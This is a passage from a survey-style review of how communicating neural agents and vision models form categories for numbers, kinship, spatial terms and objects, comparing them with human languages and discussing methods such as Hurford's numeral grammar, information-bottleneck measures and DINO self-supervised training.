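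Differences between languages are the hardest thing for a purely visual explanation to account for. A single word for green and blue fits a fixed set of visual categories, because a language can give two categories the same name. An extra border like the one in Berinmo is harder to explain, since it would divide a category that vision supposedly treats as one. De Vries and colleagues allow for local differences if the important objects in a culture have different colours, and they propose training networks on photographs from different cultures to see whether the categories differ accordingly. For Berinmo, the test would be whether such a network develops the additional border without any training on the language, and if it doesn't, the border must have come from the speakers.

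## Number words among communicating agents

Whole numbers, unlike hues, are separate from one another, yet many languages lack an exact word for each one. This suggests that the structure of the world alone does not determine categories. Xu, Liu and Regier (2020), in *Numeral Systems Across Languages Support Efficient Communication*, analysed 30 languages, whose numeral systems fall into three types.

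| Type | Example | What the words cover | Symbols needed to define the system for 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | Pirahã (Amazonia) | About 1; roughly 2 to 4; roughly 5 and up | 9 |
| Exact but limited | Kayardild (Australia) | Exactly 1, 2, 3 and 4; anything more | 17 |
| Recursive | English | Each number exactly | 117 |

A recursive system can build a numeral out of other numerals, as English builds *forty-seven* out of *forty* and *seven*. This is why 117 symbols are enough for 100 exact numbers. Giving each number an unrelated word would take about 400 symbols in the same notation.

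Xu and colleagues found that human number systems lose little precision for their level of complexity, compared with hypothetical alternatives. This result depends on people mentioning small numbers much more often than large ones.

To illustrate the effect of this need, suppose a language has five words for the numbers 1 to 20. The table gives the average number of bits the listener still lacks after hearing a word. In the middle column, each number n comes up with probability proportional to 1/n², as most of the studies below assume.

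| What the five words cover | Small numbers come up most | All numbers come up equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1; 2; 3; 4; 5–20 | 0.38 | 3.2 |
| 1–4; 5–8; 9–12; 13–16; 17–20 | 1.35 | 2.0 |

The Kayardild pattern is much better when small numbers dominate and clearly worse when they don't.

### A signalling game with the numbers 1 to 20

Carlsson, Dubhashi and Johansson (2021), in *Learning Approximate and Exact Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether two networks playing a game would develop such systems. The speaker sees a number from 1 to 20, drawn according to how often each number needs to be communicated, and sends one of ten words. The listener guesses the number, and both networks earn a reward based on how close the guess is. The researchers compared three reward functions.

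| Reward | Guess off by 1 | Guess off by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Inverse | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Exponential | 0.37 | 0.007 |

Each network has a single hidden layer of 50 units. It learns to predict the reward for each possible choice and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. For each choice, the algorithm switches off a random 30% of the hidden units. This varies the predictions, which makes the networks explore.

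The researchers trained 6,000 pairs with each reward function, using a need distribution based on how often English texts mention each number. With the linear reward, they also tried three other distributions. They inferred one from human numeral systems and another from word counts in Gooniyandi, an Australian language with words for one, two, three and many. In the third, all numbers were equally likely.

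The pairs' systems had close to the lowest communication cost possible for their number of words under every reward and every need distribution. The pairs generally used fewer words when the need distribution favoured small numbers more strongly. For these skewed distributions, the communication cost was also close to that of the human systems.

To compare the categories themselves, Carlsson and colleagues combined systems with the same number of words into one consensus system, based on how often two numbers shared a word. The consensus systems looked similar to human ones, such as those of Kayardild and Chiquitano, but were less precise for small numbers. The difference was most noticeable with the linear reward, which makes sense because a listener who confuses 1 with 2 still earns 0.95.

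The comparison includes no measure of similarity, so it is hard to say how good the match is. But there are 3,876 ways to divide the numbers 1 to 20 into five consecutive ranges, so even a rough resemblance to Kayardild is unlikely to be due to chance. A consensus always has sharp boundaries between words, so it can't show whether the networks' approximate number words are like human ones.

For those, the researchers fitted a model of human number sense in which each word corresponds to a bell curve whose width is a fixed fraction (the Weber fraction) of its centre. The best-fitting fraction was 0.31 for the linear and inverse rewards and 0.44 for the exponential one, similar to values for speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with approximate numerals.

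In people, number words probably become less precise for larger quantities because of an approximate sense of quantity that other animals share. The networks' rewards depend only on the plain distance between numbers, so they don't make 19 and 20 harder to tell apart than 1 and 2. The networks' pattern most likely comes from the need distribution, since the pair loses little reward by using a vague word for numbers that rarely come up. Similar number words could therefore have different causes in people and in networks.

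### How a grammar builds a numeral

Carlsson and colleagues left out recursive systems, which require a different kind of speaker and a different definition of efficiency. Denić and Szymanik (2024), in *Recursive Numeral Systems Optimize the Trade-off*, pointed out that all recursive systems are equally precise, so a more complicated one adds no precision. They proposed that languages instead balance the number of separate number words they need (the lexicon) against the average length of a numeral. In their sample of 128 languages, 74 have separate words for 1 to 10 and build the other numerals up to 99 from those. The languages lay on or near the frontier, the set of systems that can't improve on one measure without getting worse on the other.

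The usual way to describe such systems is a grammar that the linguist James Hurford published in 1975. Silvi, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Efficient Recursive Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it for communicating agents. Their version has two lists, the digits D and the multipliers M, and two rules:

Num → D, or Phrase, or Phrase + Num, or Phrase − Num

Phrase → Num × M

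With the digits 1 to 9 and the multiplier 10, the grammar builds 47 as follows.

1. A Num can be Phrase + Num.
2. The Phrase can be Num × M, which gives Num × M + Num.
3. Choosing 4, 10 and 7 gives 4 × 10 + 7, which has five symbols.

The grammar is recursive because a Num can contain a Phrase, which contains a Num. If the multipliers include 100, the same two rules produce 347 as 3 × 100 + 4 × 10 + 7.

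A number can be expressed in many ways. For example, 47 is both 4 × 10 + 7 and 5 × 10 − 3. Silvi and colleagues always use the shortest expression. They also measure the average length of a language's numerals, weighting each number by need. Among the numbers 1 to 99, Mandarin has separate words only for 1 to 10, and 72 of the 99 numerals have five symbols under Hurford's original rules. But the weighted average is only about 1.15 symbols, because the numbers 1 to 10 account for 95% of the need.

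### What the agents can change

In each round of the game, the speaker receives the shortest expression for a number between 1 and 50 and turns it into a message of the same length. The listener is rewarded only for identifying the exact number.

After a period of play, the procedure proposes a small change to the lexicon. It can add a number to either list, remove one, or move one between them, and fixed rules determine which number. The speaker then tries both the old and the new lexicon in further games and keeps whichever earns more reward. The procedure rejects any change that would leave some number without an expression.

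Removing 9 from the digits in the example above shrinks the lexicon from ten items to nine but makes the average numeral about 0.03 symbols longer. The numeral for 9 becomes 1 × 10 − 1, which has five symbols, while the numeral for 19 changes from 1 × 10 + 9 to 2 × 10 − 1, which is equally long.

Silvi and colleagues ran the procedure twice from each of eight randomly chosen inefficient lexicons. One had the digits 1, 4 and 12 and the multipliers 9 and 25. Its shortest expression for 2 is 4 × 9 − (1 × 25 + 1 × 9), although 2 comes up in about 15% of rounds. Over the course of 100 changes, the lexicons moved toward the frontier, and most ended close to it. They were more spread out along it than human lexicons, which mostly have about 10 to 15 items. Two runs from the same starting lexicon could end in different places.

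This is evidence that the game can select among lexicons, but the recursion doesn't emerge from it, because the agents are given the rules and can't change them. The speaker is also given expressions that are already as short as the lexicon allows. The reward depends only on correct guesses, so it doesn't penalize a large lexicon or a long numeral. Silvi and colleagues argue that the lexicons move toward the frontier because efficient languages are easier for the agents to learn. A control in which the lexicons changed at random would show how much of the movement is due to ease of learning.

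The form of the supplied grammar also strongly affects which lexicons are optimal. Hurford's original rules allow a multiplier to stand alone, so 10 can be expressed as 10, whereas the adapted version requires 1 × 10. With the original rules, one optimal lexicon of 12 items has the digits 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11 and 14 and the multipliers 4, 7 and 25. With the adapted rules, an optimal lexicon of the same size has the digits 1 to 11 and the single multiplier 12, which is much closer to human practice. The researchers changed the rules partly for this reason, so the preference for a single base can't be attributed to the agents themselves.

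### Efficient numerals that no language uses

Number systems, like the random colour vocabularies, can be efficient without resembling any language. *Recursive numeral systems are highly regular and easy to process* (Prasertsom, Silvi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Denić and Szymanik's optimal systems. It expresses 18 as 25 − 7, 20 as 5 × 4, 21 as 3 × 7 and 22 as 25 − 3. Each numeral is short, but a child who had learned some of them could hardly guess the next.

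Prasertsom and colleagues measured how regular a numeral system is by counting the bits needed to describe the smallest machine that generates all of the system's numerals and nothing else. They also measured how many bits it takes to produce or understand a numeral with that machine. None of 10,000 random systems did better than the human ones on both measures.

In *Re-examining the tradeoff between lexicon size and average morphosyntactic complexity*, Yang and Regier dealt with the same problem by restricting artificial systems to one base within any range of numbers. Human languages were still close to the frontier. Prasertsom and colleagues object that this restriction excludes irregular systems by assumption, when their absence is what needs explaining.

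Human systems may also be less efficient than these comparisons suggest. Denić and Szymanik count English *ten*, *-teen* and *-ty* as one item because they share a meaning, though a learner has to memorize all three. In *How communicatively optimal are exact numeral systems?*, Cathcart, Rubehn and colleagues (2026) counted every form that a learner can't predict in 52 languages and concluded that many of their numeral systems are decisively less efficient than expected. They also point out that nobody has worked out how far from the frontier a system can be and still count as near-optimal. Without such a standard, it is also hard to interpret how far artificial agents' systems are from the frontier.

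### Agents that look at dots

In the games so far, the speaker received a number or an arithmetic expression. Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026), in *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, gave their agents pictures of black dots. The speaker saw one picture, and the listener chose from five pictures the one with the same number of dots. The total black area was always between 5% and 10% of the picture, whatever the number of dots, so the agents couldn't go by how much black they saw.

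The researchers compared two channels, one in which the speaker sends a sequence of up to five symbols and one in which it draws a sketch with a fixed number of straight lines. Training mostly covered the numbers 1 to 5, and experiments with 1 to 20 gave similar results.

Both channels worked well for the trained numbers. With symbols, the listener chose correctly about 95% of the time, even when its picture was a different arrangement of the same number of dots. Vocabularies of 3 and 100 symbols did about equally well. Numbers made up to seven times as common in training did not get shorter messages.

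The codes did not extend to new quantities. When agents trained on 1 to 5 saw a larger number, the speaker usually reused the message for 5. In the sketch channel, agents used one drawing for all larger numbers, and it generally resembled the drawing for the highest trained number. The agents did no better on numbers left out from within the training range, and they never reused part of one message to build another.

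Applying the message for 5 to larger numbers has an effect a little like that of *muthaa*, the Kayardild word for everything above four. But Kayardild speakers also have exact words for one to four, and they use *muthaa* for larger numbers by convention. The agents had no experience of larger numbers, so the resemblance probably reflects how networks respond to unfamiliar inputs more than how they would name them.

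Mihai and colleagues conclude that pressure to communicate is enough to produce precise messages but not a system that generalizes. They suggest that generalizing is harder for numbers than for objects that vary in colour and shape, because a quantity has no separate attributes for the parts of a message to stand for. To express 47 as a combination of parts, the agents would first have to invent a division such as tens and units.

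Input format matters here too, as it did for the iterated-learning networks that developed structured messages about pairs of quantities. Both agents process the pictures with an image network already trained on captioned photographs. Captions often mention how many things a picture shows, so the agents may have started with some sensitivity to human number words, although they had to invent their own messages.

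### Learning large numbers from small ones

A regular numeral system should help a learner who hears mostly small numbers. Silvi, Prasertsom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the relationship between regularity and learnability in recursive numeral systems*, using a single network with no communication partner. The network reads a numeral one piece at a time, such as 4, ×, 10, +, 7, and has to give the number, 47. The researchers measured how quickly it learned each of 128 human systems and a set of artificial ones, including 300 random systems.

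In every experiment, small numbers dominated the training examples. When they also dominated the test, irregular systems were about as easy to learn as regular ones (the slope relating irregularity to learnability was −0.02). When the test covered 1 to 99 evenly, irregular systems were clearly harder to learn (the slope was −0.83). About 75% of the examples in the skewed test were the numbers 1 and 2, which every system can name with one word, so the test included few of the numbers where regularity helps.

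The effect of regularity was much weaker among the random systems, which were all very irregular (slope −0.26), and numeral length mattered more. In a third experiment, the researchers compared systems with the same digits, multipliers and numeral lengths as a given human system. Irregularity went with slower learning in 21 of 30 such groups, but the average slope was −0.25 with a standard error of 0.45, so this evidence is weak.

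The researchers also made the task easier by having the network answer with a point on a number line, so it never had to learn that 15 is next to 16. It also isn't clear that people benefit from regularity in the same way. Silvi and colleagues cite experiments by Holt and Barner in which regular rules gave adults little advantage in learning invented numerals, though those experiments only went up to 20 and people had only one round of learning.

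### What the researchers supplied

| Study | What the network receives | What the researchers fix | What the agents work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsson and colleagues, 2021 | A number from 1 to 20 | Need, reward for near misses, at most ten words | Which numbers share a word |
| Silvi and colleagues, 2024 | An arithmetic expression | Need, recursive rules, shortest expressions, possible changes | Which numbers get a word of their own |
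| Mihai and colleagues, 2026 | A picture of dots, through a trained image network | Range of numbers, kinds of message | A separate message for each number |
| Silvi and colleagues, 2026 | A numeral from an existing or invented system | The numerals, need in training, the number line | How to interpret the numerals |

The results of the two studies on efficiency depend heavily on the need distribution. It seems better grounded than the estimates of need for colour, because researchers can count number words in texts. But counts from English partly reflect which numbers English makes easy to say, as well as which ones people need to say. People use round numbers such as 10 and 20 more often than the 1/n² curve predicts, and Denić and Szymanik report evidence that which numbers count as round depends on a language's base.

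The curve also makes it harder to explain why recursive systems exist. The numbers 1 to 4 account for about 87% of the need between 1 and 99 under this curve, and Kayardild has an exact word for each of them. Prasertsom and colleagues argue that recursive systems would be less widespread if large numbers mattered so little, and suggest that a flatter distribution may better reflect what these systems are for. But Yang and Regier found that all 40 languages they examined were closer to the frontier under the skewed distribution than under an even one. Both could be right if everyday use shapes which numerals are short, while the occasional need for an exact large number, as in trade, determines whether a language has a recursive system.

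### Why number is a different test of the world-structure view

Supporters of the world-structure view have to explain why colour categories have borders where the world has no gaps, but for number they have to explain why not everyone distinguishes quantities that are already separate. Xu and colleagues note that the ability to judge large quantities exactly isn't universal and seems to depend on having a system of counting words. If so, the structure is in the world, but people need such a system, which some languages supply, to make full use of it. The dot-game agents learned to distinguish the quantities they were rewarded for distinguishing, but this didn't lead them to the idea that there is always a next number.

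The sharp differences between quantities can favour exact number, but they don't settle how to name each quantity. A row of 47 stones can be described equally well as four tens and a seven or as three twelves and an eleven, so it doesn't favour base ten. Yang and Regier suggest that human lexicons may have the sizes they do because people count on their fingers and toes.

This makes the choice of base a useful test for future agents. If agents with no fingers and no human data kept arriving at base ten, the human body would be an unlikely explanation, and researchers would have to look for a cause in the arithmetic or the game. The experiments so far can't be used for this test, because the grammar in Silvi and colleagues' game already requires multipliers, and Mihai and colleagues' agents never developed a base.

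## Kinship and spatial terms among communicating agents

Kinship relations are discrete, but languages group them very differently. Directions in space vary continuously, as hues do. Researchers have studied both domains with communicating agents, but much less often than colour, and they have not shown in either that the agents' categories match human ones.

### How languages group relatives

English uses *brother* for both older and younger brothers. In northern Vietnamese, an older brother is *anh*, and *em* covers younger siblings of either sex. English uses *aunt* for any sister of a parent, while Vietnamese separates a mother's younger sister (*dì*) from a father's younger sister (*cô*) and uses *bác* for a parent's older siblings of either sex. But Vietnamese has one word, *cháu*, for nieces, nephews and grandchildren, where English has *niece*, *nephew*, *grandson* and *granddaughter*.

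Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, explained this variety as a trade-off between simplicity and informativeness. They described each system with a few basic concepts, such as PARENT and FEMALE, and rules for combining them. A mother is a parent who is female, and a grandmother is the mother of a parent. A system's complexity is the smallest number of rules that defines all its words. English needs 15 rules, while Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States in which men and women use different words for their grandchildren, needs 24. Kemp and Regier measured informativeness by communication cost, weighting each relative by how often people mention that relative.

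Most of the 487 languages with complete data lay near the frontier of this trade-off. Kemp and Regier also swapped naming patterns between parts of the family tree, a test similar to the rotation test for colour. For example, if a language has four words for grandparents and one for grandchildren, the swapped version has one for grandparents and four for grandchildren. It is less informative because people mention their grandparents more often. The real systems usually did better than their swapped versions.

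In a commentary on the study, Levinson (2012) pointed out that social functions and descent from earlier cultures also shape kinship systems. Kemp and Regier agree that customs of marriage and residence probably add further constraints. Artificial agents have no such customs, so even a perfect simulation of the trade-off would omit some of what shapes human kinship systems.

### A naming game on a family tree

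Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2026), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, had pairs of neural networks invent kinship words. Both networks in a pair receive a family tree of 33 people in five generations, including the speaker, who is either a woman called Alice or a man called Bob. The tree links only parents and children, so the networks have to infer other relationships, such as sibling or aunt.

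Each network is a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates its representation of each person with information from the people linked to them. It has three layers, so information can travel three links. This is just enough to connect the speaker to every relative, since the most distant relatives, such as aunts, are three links away (up to a parent, up to a grandparent and down again).

The speaker network sends one word from a vocabulary of 128. During training, the listener picks the target from six relatives, and in the final test it picks from all 32. Le and colleagues trained 50 pairs with Gumbel-Softmax.

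To estimate how often people need to mention each relative, the researchers searched large collections of English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese text for phrases such as "my mother". They divided the counts for ambiguous words evenly, so half the uses of "my brother" went to older brothers and half to younger ones. Mothers and fathers account for about 60% of the English total. The researchers used these counts only for scoring. In training, every relative was equally likely to be the target, so the agents could not adapt their vocabularies to what speakers of a particular language talk about.

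The agents used only a few words at first, so the listener often guessed wrong. As training went on, they used more words, and their systems moved toward the optimal curve. Le and colleagues conclude that learning to communicate accurately, combined with stopping training early, is enough to produce trade-offs like those of human languages.

### Why every kinship vocabulary can be optimal

Le and colleagues adapted the IB method to kinship. In the colour version, the speaker's meaning is a blurred region around the target colour. They removed the blur, because a speaker does not confuse one relative with another. They then measured information loss L, which is the average of −log q(u|w), where q(u|w) is the probability the listener gives to the correct relative u after hearing the word w. They proved that

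L = H(U) − C + D

H(U) is the uncertainty, before the listener hears a word, about who the speaker means. C is the complexity, which is the information the word carries about the relative. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the guesses of a Bayesian listener and those of the actual listener.

A listener with mistaken beliefs is on average more surprised by the truth than a Bayesian listener, by an amount D. The Bayesian listener's remaining uncertainty is H(U) − C, the uncertainty that the word did not remove.

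D can't be negative, so the lowest possible loss at each level of complexity is H(U) − C. These values form the optimal curve, and a system's distance from it is D/√2. If the listener is Bayesian, D is zero for every vocabulary, whichever relatives share a word. The same was true in the earlier example of eight items with perfectly sharp meanings.

The table applies the identity to Le and colleagues' English counts, assuming a Bayesian listener. All five vocabularies lie exactly on the curve.

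| Vocabulary | Words | Complexity (bits) | Information loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everybody | 1 | 0 | 3.00 |
| English | 14 | 2.73 | 0.27 |
| English, but with one word for older brothers and younger sisters and another for younger brothers and older sisters | 14 | 2.73 | 0.27 |
| A separate word for each parent, child, sibling and grandparent, and two words divided at random among the other 20 relatives | 14 | 2.86 | 0.14 |
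| A separate word for each relative | 32 | 3.00 | 0 |

The partly random vocabulary might use a single word for 20 relatives, including a mother's older brother, two nieces and a grandson. It still loses only half as much information as English, because people rarely mention those relatives. On the same measure, Vietnamese loses about 0.51 bits, mostly because *con* covers both sons and daughters and *cháu* covers twelve relatives.

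The agents' distance from the curve therefore shows only how well the listener had learned the speaker's usage, not which relatives they grouped together. The human systems' distance is no more informative, because texts don't reveal how listeners interpret words, so Le and colleagues simulated the listeners. Human systems with a Bayesian listener lie on the curve by definition. The researchers also simulated millions of listeners with fixed error rates between 0.1% and 2%. The agents came closer to the curve than human systems whose simulated listeners erred 1% of the time, but the researchers chose that rate rather than measuring it in people.

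The agents' position along the curve depends on early stopping. The training objective doesn't penalize complexity, so Le and colleagues saved the networks at many points and used the version whose accuracy was closest to the human system's, which is about 87% on the English counts. They reasonably compare early stopping to people's limited lifespans, but they chose the stopping point using the human data. The colour-naming networks of Chaabouni and colleagues are better evidence on this point, because they stopped at low complexity without a human target.

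Accuracy doesn't reveal the groupings either. In a separate test in which all relatives counted equally, pairs limited to 16 words reached about 50%, the maximum for any grouping. If a word covers k of the 32 relatives, the listener identifies each of them correctly about 1/k of the time, so each word adds 1/32 to the accuracy regardless of k. Sixteen words therefore give 16/32, whether they have meanings like *aunt* and *nephew* or group relatives at random.

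### What could make the groupings human-like

The kinship game gives no credit for near misses, so a listener who confuses two aunts does as badly as one who confuses an aunt with a grandson. The colour games favour words for compact regions because mistakes between similar colours are penalised less or rarely arise, but nothing comparable in the kinship game favours a sensible category over a random one. If the agents did group relatives as people do, this would most likely come from the networks and what the researchers gave them.

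Besides the links in the family tree, the agents receive four labels for each person: their sex, whether it matches the speaker's, whether they are older than the speaker, and whether they are older than the speaker's parent. The researchers designed these labels to reflect the distinctions in Kemp and Regier's rules, so a network that treats people with similar labels alike will tend to use words that fit those rules.

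The researchers also pruned the tree, keeping only the shortest path from each person to the speaker. Human kinship words are defined by such paths, so the pruned tree is already close to a list of definitions. Pruning raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Using a graph network that processes the parent and child links separately raised it by a similar amount. Both choices could also influence the groupings.

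Le and colleagues don't report which relatives the agents group under one word, and apparently no other study has compared the kinship categories of communicating agents with human ones. Several existing methods could make this comparison. Kemp and Regier's rule count depends on which relatives share a word, since "an older brother or a younger sister" takes more rules to define than "brother", although the basic concepts in their rules come from anthropologists. The swapping test would show whether the agents give more words to the relatives who come up most often, provided that training reflected how often people need to refer to each relative.

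NID could also measure how far the agents' groupings are from those of real languages. If we give each relative their most common name in Le and colleagues' counts and weight all relatives equally, the NID between English and Vietnamese is about 0.27. Random groupings with the same sizes would average about 0.44, so an NID of 0.4 between the agents' words and English would be close to chance.

### Frames of reference

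Words for space pose another problem, because the same position can have several correct descriptions. Suppose a ball lies near a parked car. A speaker could say that it is north of the car, at the car's right-hand side, or behind the car as seen from where the speaker stands. Each description uses a different frame of reference, the coordinate system that gives a spatial word its meaning. The first uses an absolute frame, based on fixed bearings; the second uses an intrinsic frame, based on the car's own front and back; and the third uses a relative frame, based on the position of a viewer. If the speaker walks around to the opposite side of the car, the ball is in front of the car in the relative frame, but its position in the other two frames hasn't changed.

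Languages differ in which frames they use. Guugu Yimithirr, an Aboriginal language of Queensland, has no words for left and right. According to *Orientations of linear stone arrangements in New South Wales* (2012), its speakers locate things with word roots for four quadrants: *gungga* (north), *naga* (east), *jiba* (south) and *guwa* (west).

Languages that use a relative frame also differ in how they apply it to things without a front of their own. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three conventions, which the table illustrates with a red ball beside a blue one.

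| Convention | Example | Red ball between the viewer and the blue ball | Red ball on the viewer's right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected | English | In front of the blue ball | To its right |
| Translated | Hausa | Behind it | To its right |
| Rotated | Tamil | In front of it | To its left |

A Hausa speaker applies the viewer's own directions to the blue ball, so its front is the side farthest from the viewer. A Tamil speaker treats the ball like a person facing the viewer, so the ball's left is on the viewer's right. All three conventions are equally simple, and equally informative if speaker and listener share them, so efficiency gives no reason to expect one over another.

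### Agents that refer to positions

Agents would need a shared convention of this kind only if they saw a scene from different places, and in most games they don't. In *Speaking Your Language* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2024), the scene is a row of different whole numbers. The speaker sees five neighbouring numbers from the row with the target blanked out. The listener sees the whole row and must pick the missing number from several candidates. The speaker doesn't know the target or where the five numbers lie in the row, so it usually identifies the target by its position relative to a number it can see. A message has three symbols, each from a set of 26.

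All 16 pairs identified the target more than 98% of the time. To interpret the messages, the researchers measured which symbols occurred with which numbers and positions more often than chance. Nearly every pair had special messages for the two places at each end of the row, where the blank's position in the speaker's view reveals where the target is. One pair used "11 11 11" for the first place and "0 11 11" for the second. In about a quarter of the pairs, the researchers found messages made of separate parts. For example, one pair used 7 to mean that the target was two places from a certain number, and "0 2" to mean that the number was 18.

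Lipinski and colleagues then tested this dictionary by using it to compose new messages, which they sent to the listeners. A listener who guessed would be right 20% of the time. The messages for the ends of the row worked 90% of the time. Messages that combined a position with a number worked only 30% of the time on average, although one pair reached 78%, and leaving out the position lowered the average to 22%. The agents clearly communicate about relative position, but how they do so in most cases is still unknown.

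The result provides little evidence about whether agents would develop human-like spatial terms. The positions the researchers decoded are exact offsets such as "two places away", whereas *left* and *near* each group many positions together. Both agents also read the row in the same order, so they can't disagree about which way is left. The game could equally be about time, with *before* and *after* in place of *left* and *right*. In *It's About Time* (2023), agents began to refer to earlier rounds only after the researchers changed the networks' architecture, and adding a training objective of predicting over time didn't help, so the learner's design seems to matter for this kind of reference too.

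The earlier paper *Perspective alignment in spatial language* did give its agents different viewpoints. Two robots watched a moving ball and described its movement to each other. They could not develop a shared language if each described the ball from its own position and ignored the other's. They succeeded when each could work out what the other saw and check whose perspective a description fit. This suggests that agents need to take each other's perspective before any convention for spatial words can spread, but it doesn't show which convention they would choose or why.

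In *Learning to cooperate* (2020), one agent guided another through simple simulated spaces. When the agents had to compress their information, their signals resembled directions along lines ("go down that way") in spaces made of layers, and step-by-step paths in more regular spaces. The paper compares this with experiments in which people described mazes differently depending on the layout.

Lipinski and colleagues describe their agents' language as the first emergent language with spatial references, though the review by Boldt and Mortensen lists a 2023 study of agents that learn about the positions of several objects. Either way, the evidence is thin, and none of these studies seems to measure how closely the agents' spatial words match those of a human language, so they can't support any of the four explanations for a match.

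### English directions in other languages

Researchers have made the comparison for models that learned from human pictures and text, which do use human spatial words. Lee and colleagues tested nine vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on generated pictures in which a red ball moves around a blue one in steps of 10 degrees. The models answered questions such as "From the camera's viewpoint, is the red ball behind the blue ball?" For each convention, the researchers computed an ideal curve, in which the probability of answering "yes" is 1 at the exact direction and falls smoothly to 0 at the opposite one. The error is the typical difference between the model's probabilities and this curve, and random answers score about 46.

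In English, six of the nine models fitted the reflected convention best, as English speakers do, and the other three showed no clear preference. The models were much less flexible than people. When a question specified the viewpoint of a person in the scene or of an object with its own front, such as a car, their accuracy was close to chance (50%).

Lee and colleagues then translated the questions into 108 other languages with Google's translation service and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer them. The table gives its error for three languages whose speakers prefer different conventions.

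| | English | Tamil | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected | 35.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Rotated | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| Translated | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |
| Speakers' preference | Reflected | Rotated | Translated |

GPT-4o followed the English convention in all three languages. This is good evidence for the inheritance view, because neither the world nor efficiency favours the reflected convention. The researchers suggest that the cause is training on captions machine-translated from English. Another possible cause is that captions describe pictures on a screen, for which the viewer's perspective is natural.

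However, the fit in Tamil and Hausa is loose, at 5 or 6 points better than random answers. The questions were machine-translated, so the result may partly reflect the translated wording. Hausa speakers can also use the English-like interpretation, although they don't usually prefer it. Among speakers of Indigenous languages, those who are more proficient in Spanish use the reflected convention more often in their own language. A human-like learner exposed mostly to English might therefore also carry the English convention into Hausa.

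Lee and colleagues left out the absolute frame because it causes little ambiguity. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) tested 28 language models on compass directions, and even those trained to reason step by step did not answer all the questions reliably. The test measured competence, so it doesn't show whether a model would choose compass terms where a Guugu Yimithirr speaker would.

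### This and that

Words such as *this* and *that* divide space by distance. English has two, and Japanese and Korean have three. *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models with data that Coventry and colleagues published in 2023 on 874 speakers of 29 languages. The speakers, who believed they were in a memory experiment, saw a disc on a long table and named the shape on it in three words, such as "that black cross". The farther away the disc was, the more often they used *that* or its equivalent. The pattern also varied by language. At a middle distance, Japanese speakers tended to use the middle word, *sono*, but Korean speakers tended to use the word for distant things, *jeo*.

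Watanabe and colleagues made 60 computer-generated images of such a disc at 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75 metres. The models' choices changed less with distance than people's did, especially those of the two models in Google's Gemma 3 family. In Japanese and Korean, the models gave the word for distant things a probability below 5% at every distance, except for the largest model in Japanese.

Some of the difference may come from the test itself. The analysis includes only images for which a model named the colour and shape correctly, and the smallest model did so for only 12 of the 60 images in Japanese. *Sono* often marks things near the listener, but the scenes show only a table and a disc, with no listener. People are also more likely to use *that* for things they can't reach, but reach doesn't apply to a model looking at a picture.

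To study spatial terms in communicating agents, researchers could place two agents on opposite sides of a simulated table, let each reach only part of it, and have them name discs for each other without any human words. They could then compare the results with Coventry and colleagues' human data. If pairs developed a word for things near the listener, as Japanese speakers have, the researchers could vary how far each agent can reach and see whether the distances at which they switch words also change.

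## Object categories found by vision models without labels

The view that categories follow the structure of the world should be easiest to support for objects, because there is a gap between dogs and cats but none between neighbouring hues. However, most of the object networks discussed so far learned from labels or captions that people wrote, so they can't show whether a network would find the gap without them. Self-supervised models are a better test because they learn without category labels, from a task that researchers make out of the data itself. If such a model groups pictures of dogs together, it did not get that category from labels, although people still chose the pictures and the task.

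### Matching two crops of one photograph

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called DINO. It uses two networks, a student and a teacher, that have the same architecture but different weights. Both are usually vision transformers, which cut a picture into small square patches and pass information between the patches.

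1. The algorithm takes several random crops from one photograph. Two of them are large, typically covering more than half of the picture, and the others are small. It also changes the colours and blurs some of the crops.
2. The student processes all the crops, and the teacher processes only the large ones.
3. Each network turns each crop into a set of probabilities over a long list of slots, which have no meaning at the outset.
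4. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities for one crop move closer to the teacher's probabilities for a different crop of the same photograph.
5. The teacher's weights move a tiny distance toward the student's, so the teacher is a running average of recent versions of the student.

The quantity that the student minimizes in step 4 is the cross-entropy

−Σ P_teacher(k) log P_student(k)

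where the sum runs over all slots k. The update in step 5 is

teacher ← λ · teacher + (1 − λ) · student

where λ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 over the course of training.

Suppose a small crop shows a dog's ear and a large one shows the whole dog. To match the teacher, the student must produce similar outputs for both. Because the ears of many dogs look similar, training presumably moves photographs of different dogs toward the same slots, even though the algorithm never compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same kind of thing.

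The student could also match the teacher perfectly if both networks gave the same output for every picture. In this failure, called collapse, either one slot gets all the probability or all slots get equal probability. DINO prevents collapse with two adjustments to the teacher's output, each of which guards against one form but encourages the other.

Centering subtracts each slot's average score over recent pictures, so a slot that scores highly on everything loses its advantage. Centering alone pushes the output toward equal probabilities. Sharpening divides the teacher's scores by a low temperature, which exaggerates small differences. If there are only two slots and one scores 0.1 higher, it gets 73% of the probability at the student's temperature of 0.1 but 92% at the teacher's starting temperature of 0.04. Sharpening alone lets one slot dominate. When Caron and colleagues removed either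 adjustment, the networks collapsed.

The network's accuracy also depends on the teacher changing slowly. With an exact copy of the student as the teacher, accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A teacher frozen for one full pass through the data gave 66.6%, and the running average gave 72.8%.

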